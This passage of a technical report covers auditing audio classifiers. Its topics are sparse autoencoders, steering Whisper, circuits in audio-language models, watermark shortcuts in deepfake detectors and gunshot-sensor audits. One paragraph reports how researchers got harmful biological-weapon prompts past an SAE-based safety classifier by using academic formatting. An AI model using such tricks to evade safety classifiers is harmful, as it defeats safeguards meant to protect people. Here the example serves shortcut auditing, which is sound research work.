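Stable features may still describe the network poorly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of SAEs on artificial data built from known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. On real networks, SAEs whose features were partly fixed at random scored about as well as fully trained ones on three common measures (0.87 against 0.90, 0.69 against 0.72, and 0.73 against 0.72). An auditor who finds a convincing feature should therefore check how many equally convincing ones a partly random SAE produces.

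### Erasing a vowel

Aparin and colleagues tested how neatly HuBERT's features separate sounds, using recordings of five people saying the names of English letters. They ranked the features by how well each distinguished the letter "A" from the other letters, removed them in that order and trained a new classifier after each removal.

The new classifiers could recognise "A" until about 1,152 features (19%) were removed. They could still recognise the other vowels well until more than 27% were removed, so the features for "A" were partly separate. The classifiers needed only one or two of a vowel's best features to recognise it, but erasing the information meant removing many features, because many carry some of it.

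The figure of 1,152 depends on the classifier. With a standard penalty on large weights, "A" disappeared after the researchers removed only 160 to 400 features. They prefer the figure of 1,152 because the penalty may stop a classifier from using information that is still there. They also admit that the unpenalised classifiers were unstable because there were more features than training recordings.

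The same pattern held for background noise. About 10 to 150 features were enough to achieve most of the accuracy on two-way tasks such as separating clean from noisy speech, but removing the information completely took around 2,000. Any classifier trained afterwards could therefore probably still detect a hum even if the one feature that appears to represent it were deleted.

### Steering Whisper away from false speech

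Steering means changing features while the model runs and watching its output. It is an intervention inside the network, so it can show that features matter and not just that they exist. Aparin and colleagues used it on Whisper's habit of detecting speech in recordings without any. They trained a classifier to predict these errors from the SAE features, took the 100 features with the largest weights and pushed each one in the direction that made an error less likely:

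steered vector = decoder(f + α × s)

Here, s contains −1 or +1 for the chosen features and 0 for the rest, and α sets the strength. The table gives the share of clips in which Whisper wrongly detected speech and the share of words it got wrong on ordinary audiobook speech. The "simple vector" is the difference between Whisper's average activity on clips that cause the error and on clips that do not.

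| Test | Whisper alone | SAE inserted, no steering | Simple vector | SAE steering, α = 1 | SAE steering, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assorted noises (MUSAN) | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Everyday sounds (FSD50K) | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Background noise (WHAM!) | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Word errors | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.3% | 5.5% | 98.4% |

The researchers report that, on average, moderate steering cut false detections from 0.37 to 0.11 and raised word errors from 5.1% to 5.5%. Stronger steering almost eliminated false detections, but Whisper then got nearly every word wrong, so the features evidently affect more than false detections.

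About a quarter of the improvement came from inserting the SAE without steering anything. The SAE rebuilds Whisper's vectors imperfectly, and on the WHAM! recordings this alone lowered the rate from 0.51 to 0.36. The researchers say the effect needs further study. Anyone who steers with an SAE should use this condition as the baseline, or they will attribute the effect of the SAE's errors to the features.

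The follow-up study, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), traces these hallucinations to internet training data that paired silence, noise or music with unrelated text. Steering reduced the share of non-speech clips that passed Whisper's own speech filter from 72.63% to 14.11% for the small model and from 86.88% to 27.33% for large-v3. Simple linear classifiers could also predict these failures from Whisper's ordinary vectors, though steering those vectors directly worked less well. Both studies measure errors by Whisper's own estimates, not by reading its transcripts.

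### An audit of seven frozen encoders

Batra and colleagues examined seven frozen encoders with SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder is similar to an SAE but uses a layer's sparse features to predict the next layer's vector. If it predicts well, researchers might be able to follow a cue through the network feature by feature.

The best transcoders explained 99.8% of the variance in the next layer, but none of the routes between layers in the Whisper encoder was specific to a single class of sound. Across all transitions, a transcoder's predictive accuracy correlated only weakly (0.123) with how specific its features were. A good reconstruction score is thus little evidence that an auditor will be able to interpret the features.

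The researchers also corrupted the recordings. The direction of Whisper's vectors changed little, but the sparse features that mattered for classification became inactive, and Whisper's score fell more than any other encoder's. For example, if a vector changed from (10, 1) to (10, 0), the cosine similarity would be 0.995, but a classifier that depends on the second number would lose all its evidence. Comparing whole vectors before and after a change of microphone could therefore miss this kind of failure.

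Encoders also differed in how many features they used as evidence for a label. CLAP-HTSAT, which learned to match sounds with text, concentrated the evidence in about eight features on average, few enough for an auditor to listen to examples of each. The speech encoders used more features, and more of these responded to several classes.

### Giving features names

Faisal and colleagues automated the naming of features in Qwen2-Audio. Their software picks four clips for each feature, then uses one model to caption the clips and another to summarise the captions. On FSD50K, the names reached an F1 of 0.60 against the collection's own labels. The same procedure scored 0.08 on the numbers in the model's ordinary vectors instead of SAE features. Experts rated the names for SAE features 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for those from the ordinary vectors.

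The comparison may make neurons look worse than they are, because those ordinary vectors are the running totals that one layer passes to the next, and there is no particular reason for a concept to correspond to a single number in a total. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked instead at the neurons in the intermediate step of each layer of language models and found that they form as sparse a set of features as an SAE provides.

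The way the naming procedure ranks clips also makes it unsuitable for finding artifacts. The software multiplies a feature's average activity over a clip by the share of the clip in which the feature is active. Suppose a feature responds with a strength of 10 to a click lasting 1% of one clip, and with a strength of 0.1 to a steady hiss throughout another. The clip with the click scores (10 × 0.01) × 0.01 = 0.001 and the clip with the hiss scores 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the feature would be named after the hiss.

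The software also keeps only features whose top clips resemble each other according to a model trained on sounds and captions. If a feature responds to one telephone codec, its top clips might be of a dog, a violin and a weather report. The model would rate these clips as dissimilar, so the software would probably discard the feature, even though it is the kind an auditor most wants to see.

An auditor can instead name features by measuring how they relate to acoustic properties. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses linear probes to connect features with pitch, amplitude and timbre. An auditor could do the same with noise level, frequency range or the length of the opening silence, although this again requires listing the suspected properties in advance.

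### A circuit for preferring text

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a certain behaviour. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) looked for circuits in Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox, two audio-language models that tend to favour text over sound when the two conflict. The researchers gave each model a spoken sentence and a written one that contradicted it, and asked a question with two possible answers. One pair of sentences disagreed about whether open or closed stations appear in normal font on a map. When the text came last, Qwen2-Audio followed it about 70% of the time.

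To find the circuits, they changed the key fact in one input and used a version of integrated gradients to estimate how much each component's response affected the answer. They kept the smallest set of components that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance, which was 20% of the components in Qwen2-Audio and 10% in Ultravox. They then replaced the activity of the text circuit or the audio circuit with its average. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the audio.

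| Fact changed | Qwen2-Audio: intact | Text circuit off | Audio circuit off | Ultravox: intact | Text circuit off | Audio circuit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Negation | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.06 |
| Number | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Time | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The models had clearly retained information from the audio even when they answered from the text. A probe would have found that information and might have led an auditor to think the models were using it to answer.

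Cho and colleagues go further and conclude that the text circuit actively suppresses the audio. The experiment doesn't establish this, because switching off the text circuit also removes the text's evidence. A model that only gave text more weight than audio would also switch to the audio answer. In their other experiment, they copied the audio's activity from later layers into earlier ones, which raised Qwen2-Audio's average from 0.30 to 0.46. This result fits either explanation, because the copying strengthens the audio.

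The study also used synthetic voices and tested only the words they spoke, so it does not show how the models handle tone of voice or background sound. Circuits that make up a fifth of a network with billions of parameters are far too large for anyone to read, so although they help with experiments, they do not explain how the network works.

### Looking for shortcuts nobody suspected

None of these audio studies reports a shortcut that researchers did not already suspect. Tests of inputs and outputs had already revealed Whisper's false transcriptions and the preference for text. The audit of seven encoders unexpectedly found features that stop working in noise, but this weakness is a sign of domain shift rather than a shortcut.

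Aparin and colleagues describe an example from text, in which researchers trained a linear classifier on SAE features to recognise prompts about biological weapons. One of the features responded to academic formatting, which the classifier counted as evidence that a prompt was harmless. The researchers could then get harmful prompts past the classifier by using that formatting.

The same approach should work for a sound classifier with a linear output layer. If the layer multiplies the encoder's vector x by weights v, and d_j is the column of the SAE's decoder for feature j, the result splits into

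v · x = Σ f_j (v · d_j) + v · b_dec + v · (x − x̂)

Each term f_j (v · d_j) is one feature's contribution to the score. The auditor can sort the features by their average contribution and play the clips that activate the top ones. The last term is the contribution of whatever the SAE did not reconstruct. If it is large, the shortcut may be in that part.

It is doubtful that this would beat simpler tests. AudioSAE cites work on language models in which SAE features were no better than linear probes at several classification tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reaches a similar conclusion about attempts to use such features in practice. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a plain classifier on the raw vectors as its baseline and measures how much accuracy in recognising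 accents is lost when sparse features are used instead.

The simpler tests also need much less data. Training a classifier on silence takes a few hundred recordings and no access to the network, and it exposed the background noise in the Pitt corpus without anyone having to name the cue. Training one SAE took almost 2,800 hours of audio, and each layer needed a separate SAE.

An SAE could still be worth using when the cue occurs during the speech, because a test on silence would miss it. An auditor could test this by adding a faint codec trace to the speech and checking whether a feature for it appears near the top of the list. Repeating the test with several SAEs trained from different random starting points would show how much the result depends on the starting point.

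## Auditing a closed commercial system and repairing a shortcut

A bank that buys fake-speech detection as an online service usually gets neither the network nor its training data. It can only submit recordings and read the scores, so it can't use probes, gradients or sparse autoencoders. It can still hide parts of a recording and see how the score changes, but this takes many queries. If the bank already suspects a particular cue, it can test for it with far fewer queries by submitting pairs of recordings that differ only in that cue.

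### Paired testing

The auditor makes two versions of each clip that differ in one property, submits both and compares the scores. The speaker, words and room are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain a difference. Both files should go through the same software and have the same format. They should also reach the service at about the same time, because the vendor may replace the model without notice. Submitting some files twice shows how much the scores vary for identical input, and a third version with a different change of similar strength is a control.

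If the service returns only labels, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which ignores all clips whose label stays the same. Suppose adding the property changes b clips from "genuine" to "fake" and c clips from "fake" to "genuine". If the property has no effect, each change is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

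p = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses)

If nine labels change to "fake" and none change back, p is 2 × 0.5⁹, or 0.004. If 13 change to "fake" and four change back, the net change is still nine, but p is 0.049. Five changes, all in the same direction, give a p of 0.06, so an auditor who uses the usual threshold of 0.05 needs at least six changed labels, however many clips the test includes. The test also assumes that the clips are independent, so 100 recordings of one speaker are much weaker evidence than recordings of 100 speakers.

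Scores are more informative than labels, because a clip's score can rise from 10% to 40% without changing its label.

### A watermark that became a shortcut

Some speech synthesisers add a watermark, an inaudible signal that identifies their output as synthetic. For example, Resemble AI's free Chatterbox software adds one called PerTh to every clip. If a developer trains a detector on such clips and ordinary human speech, the watermark predicts which clips are labelled synthetic.

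Müller and Debus (2026), in *The Watermark Shortcut*, trained two versions of the detector AASIST on ASVspoof 2019, one with PerTh added to all the fakes in the training set and one without it. They also trimmed the opening and closing silence, which raised the error rates but removed a known shortcut. The table gives the EER in percent, averaged over three training runs.

| Test collection | Recordings with the mark | Clean training | Marked fakes in training |
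|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | Fakes only | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | None | 13.8 | 31.2 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | Genuine only | 16.4 | 74.6 |
| ASVspoof 2019 | All | 12.9 | 17.4 |
| ASVspoof 2021, logical access | None | 14.3 | 23.0 |
| In-the-Wild | None | 18.7 | 27.4 |

The first row corresponds to an ordinary held-out test, in which the test fakes carry the same mark as the training fakes. A developer who ran only that test would pick the detector with the shortcut. When only genuine speech carried the mark, that detector did far worse than chance.

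The clean detector, which serves as the control, had an EER of 10.7% with the mark on the fakes and 16.4% with the mark on genuine speech, although Müller and Debus write that it "barely moves". PerTh may therefore make a network slightly more likely to classify a recording as fake, even if the network never trained on the mark. This effect is small compared with the rise from 0.7% to 74.6%.

The EER of 17.4% when every recording had the mark understates the harm, because the evaluator can move the threshold to suit the test. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detector with the shortcut flagged 58% of marked genuine recordings as fake and missed 80% of unmarked fakes. The clean detector's rates were 0.3% and 37%. Two other network designs showed the same pattern, with EERs of 80.3% and 67.0% when only genuine speech had the mark.

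### The same test on a commercial detector

Müller and Debus then submitted 100 genuine English clips, with and without watermarks, to a commercial detector. They report totals but not which clips changed label, so most of the p-values calculated here with McNemar's test are ranges.

| Mark on genuine speech | Average "fakeness" score | False alarms out of 100 | p-value against no mark |
|---|---|---|---|
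| None | 7.8% | 4 | – |
| PerTh | 19.3% | 13 | 0.004 to 0.049 |
| SilentCipher | 13.1% | 10 | 0.03 to 0.18 |
| AudioSeal | 13.0% | 7 | 0.25 to 0.55 |
| WavMark | 4.3% | 0 | 0.125 |
| All four | 15.9% | 8 | 0.125 to 0.39 |

Only the increase for PerTh has a p-value below 0.05 regardless of which clips changed. Even that result is borderline, because testing five variants makes it more likely that at least one will fall below 0.05 by chance. A common correction lowers the threshold to 0.01, which PerTh would meet only if none of the four original false alarms disappeared. The increase for SilentCipher may be real, but the sample cannot establish it, and the label changes for AudioSeal and WavMark could easily be due to chance. Comparing the individual scores might settle more of these cases.

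The case for PerTh is stronger than its p-value alone would make it, because the vendor confirmed the cause. The vendor's training data contained substantial amounts of speech from Chatterbox and two other synthesisers that add PerTh by default. Müller and Debus suggest that SilentCipher and AudioSeal also occurred in the training data, but the vendor confirmed only PerTh. Clips with all four marks caused fewer false alarms than clips with PerTh alone, which does not fit the explanation well, although the difference may be due to chance.

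Müller (2026) acknowledges in a web summary of the study that outsiders cannot verify the vendor's confirmation. Müller works for Resemble AI, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it makes PerTh and also sells a fake-speech detector. The researchers have published about 7,000 clips, with and without marks, so others can repeat the test on any detector.

The commercial detector still caught nearly all the fakes without a watermark, with an average score of about 99%, so it had evidently learned other cues as well. For this detector, the harm from the shortcut was therefore false alarms, because someone could discredit a genuine recording by adding a watermark to it.

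### Balancing the cue

To repair the shortcut, Müller and Debus retrained AASIST on the clean ASVspoof 2019 training set plus a copy with PerTh in every recording. Half of each class then had the mark, so the mark no longer predicted the label. The EER on unmarked speech fell from 31.2% to 14.4%, close to the clean detector's 13.8%. It also fell to 14.6% on ASVspoof 2021 and 17.4% on In-the-Wild. Adding the mark to genuine speech changed the false alarm rate by less than one percentage point.

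Balancing works well here because software can add PerTh to any recording and the watermark contains no evidence of how the speech sounds. A decoder's trace is harder to balance because it also helps detect some fakes, as Xiao and colleagues found with the Mimi codec. Balancing also covers only the cues the developer has listed. The repaired AASIST was trained and retested with PerTh as the only watermark.

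### Trimming and new data

Trimming removes a cue from both classes instead of making it equally common in each. It suits silence at the start of a recording, but it can also remove real evidence and usually lowers accuracy. Elabid and Arar cite earlier work on fakes from end-to-end synthesisers, which turn text into a waveform with a single network. These fakes remained harder to detect without silence, even after retraining.

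A gentler option is to shift the timing of the training clips at random, which makes the opening silence a less reliable cue. *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) reports that this nearly eliminated the difference between a video detector's results on trimmed and untrimmed test clips. Retesting on both versions is sensible because a good score on untrimmed clips alone could still come from the silence.

New recordings are necessary for cues that software cannot easily edit, such as how patients joined a study. They help only if the cue is less closely tied to the label than it was in the original recordings. In the earlier example, silence indicates the right label for 98% of a collection and traces of synthesis do so for 85%. If silence is uninformative in the new recordings, they must make up more than about 27% of the combined collection for the traces to predict the label more accurately than silence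 does. Even then, a network that can distinguish the old recordings from the new ones could keep using silence for the old ones.

New data can also make a detector worse. Rubio and colleagues found that ASVspoof 5 recordings made theirs more sensitive to noise. Training only on genuine recordings avoids learning from labelled fakes, but it can reduce accuracy on familiar types of fake.

The auditor has to repeat the whole checklist after each of these repairs. Suppose that, in the same collection, silence predicts the label for 98% of the recordings and the microphone predicts it for 95%. Changing the microphone may have little visible effect while the silence is still there. Once the silence is gone, the microphone becomes the strongest cue and still outweighs the traces of synthesis. The repair may also add an artifact, such as a click at each cut. The retest should include some new pairs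 that the developer has never had, because a developer can train on the old ones.

### Showing that a cue no longer matters

Finding no significant difference in a retest does not prove that a repair worked, because a small test can miss a real effect. An equivalence test is more demanding. The auditor chooses the largest acceptable difference in advance, for example 2 percentage points, and checks that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. For n pairs, an approximate 99% interval for the change in the share of clips labelled fake is

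(b − c) / n ± 2.576 × √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

If one label changes in each direction among 100 pairs, the interval is −3.6 to 3.6 points, so the detector fails the test although only two labels changed. If there are 1,000 pairs and 12 labels change one way and eight the other, the interval is −0.8 to 1.6 points and the detector passes.

*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (Müller, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to Resemble AI's own detector, but with separate groups instead of pairs. Half of the 10,240 clips were genuine and half were fake, and half the sentences were typical of fraud. Overall accuracy was 98.3%. The 99% interval for the difference between harmless and fraudulent sentences was −0.7 to 0.6 points, well within the study's margin of 2 points. As a control, the researchers split the clips at random and got an interval of similar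 width.

The evidence about speakers is weaker. The formula treats the clips as independent, but speakers recorded more than one sentence and the fakes imitate their voices. The intervals for gender, age and region should therefore probably be wider than reported, and the one for region already reached 1.7 points. The researchers also compared these groups only on genuine and fake clips combined. A detector that labeled women's voices genuine too often would make fewer errors on genuine clips of women and more on fake ones, and these could partly cancel out in the combined results.

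A detector can ignore words and accents and still use a shortcut, so the paper's conclusion that its detector relies on acoustic artifacts of synthetic speech doesn't follow. Two of the eight synthesisers were versions of Chatterbox, which adds the PerTh watermark by default, and the paper does not mention switching it off. A detector that relied on PerTh would catch those fakes whatever the speaker said.

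Public rankings have the same limitation. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) describes, from the winning vendor's viewpoint, the Podonos leaderboard, which compares 28 detectors and keeps its labels private. Private labels make it harder to tune a system to the test, but a detector can still rank highly by using a cue that happens to distinguish the test's fakes from its real recordings.

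### An aggression detector for schools

In 2019 the news organisation ProPublica published one of the more direct tests of a deployed sound classifier. *Methodology*, by Kao and Gillum, describes how they bought a microphone with software from the company Sound Intelligence meant to detect aggressive voices. They rewired it to accept recordings and tested it with 40 students at two high schools.

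During about two hours of group games without any aggression, the device raised 565 false alarms, including 402 for screams or shouts, 75 for loud discussion and 43 for laughter. In a separate test with pairs of students, it detected 30 of 65 screams and shouts (46%) that listeners judged aggressive, and raised an alarm for 17 of 50 (34%) that they judged harmless. The difference between these rates could be due to chance. The journalists warn that the figures from the group games do not represent the false alarm rate in normal use.

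To find out which cues mattered, Kao and Gillum compared 2,000 short clips that the device scored as aggressive with 2,000 that it did not. The clips scored as aggressive tended to be higher in pitch, with more high-frequency energy and a rougher tone. These are only correlations, since excited students change their pitch, roughness and loudness together. The rewired device would have allowed a paired test, such as playing the same laugh at two pitches.

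The device also missed many high-pitched shrieks. Sound Intelligence suggested that the device might not process the highest frequencies, or that shrieks might resemble the baby cries in its training data, which the company had labelled non-aggressive. In the second case, the device would be relying on a learned cue, but the journalists could not check this without the training data. They also got no direct answer when they asked whether any of the data came from schools.

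### Police gunshot sensors

Audits of gunshot sensors mostly measure what happened after an alert. SoundThinking's ShotSpotter system uses networks of microphones to locate suspected gunfire and alert the police. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts and found records of gun-crime evidence for 9.1% of them. About a sixth of the alerts had no recorded outcome, and the office said its study concerned operational value, not technological accuracy.

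The New York City Comptroller's 2024 *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* shows how little police records reveal about the accuracy of gunshot alerts. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. A shooter may leave no casings or witnesses, so some unconfirmed alerts were probably real. If the police classified the confirmed and unfounded alerts correctly, between 13% and 95% of all alerts were right.

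The city's contract measured performance with a formula that could reward false alarms:

alerts / (alerts + missed shootings + shootings dismissed as other sounds)

In Manhattan in January 2022, there were 102 alerts, 18 missed shootings and two wrongly dismissed ones, which gives a score of 84%. Adding 102 false alerts would have raised the score to 91%, above the 90% target.

SoundThinking advertises an accuracy of 97%. Max (2023), in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, explains that this figure counts an error only if the police notice and report it and the company agrees. Max heads the forensic science division of a public defender's office, which represents people accused on such evidence, but the objection is valid because most unreported errors would count as successes.

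These records reveal even less about learned cues because employees review the algorithm's decisions and can change them before the police receive an alert, so an alert doesn't show what the algorithm decided. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that in a Chicago murder case, the algorithm classified a sound as a firecracker with 98% confidence and a reviewer changed the label to gunshot. The suspect spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The company said in 2021 that reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time. According to a company letter cited by Max, reviewers rejected 94% of the algorithm's gunfire classifications in Chicago over eleven months of that year. The two figures may cover different sets of sounds.

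Outside auditors therefore need the audio and the algorithm's original scores, but they rarely get them. CBS News reported in 2026 that Chicago does not own the data ShotSpotter collected there. In Detroit, researchers used public data and a records request to study response times and arrests. One of them told Michigan Public (*Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter*, 2026) that better data on victims' outcomes and ambulance response times could have made the study more conclusive. Those data would help assess the system's benefits, but they would not show which cues it uses. San José appears to be the only US city that requires its police to publish accuracy data for gunshot sensors, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling*.

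In a controlled test, unlike in these records, the source of every sound can be known. Max describes a 2011 test of a rival system, SECURES, in which independent organisers fired guns and set off firecrackers in two Virginia cities. SoundThinking's own live-fire test took place in open spaces on a quiet night, with more microphones than usual, and did not measure false alarms. To also study which cues the algorithm uses, testers could fire a gun and set off a firecracker at the same spot, repeat this among tall buildings and in traffic, and record the algorithm's score before anyone reviews it.

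Chicago announced a trial of replacement technology in six police districts in 2026. The mayor's statement did not explain how the city would measure the technology's effectiveness or whether it would publish the results before deciding, according to Fox Chicago's *Chicago launches public safety technology pilot two years after ShotSpotter ended*.
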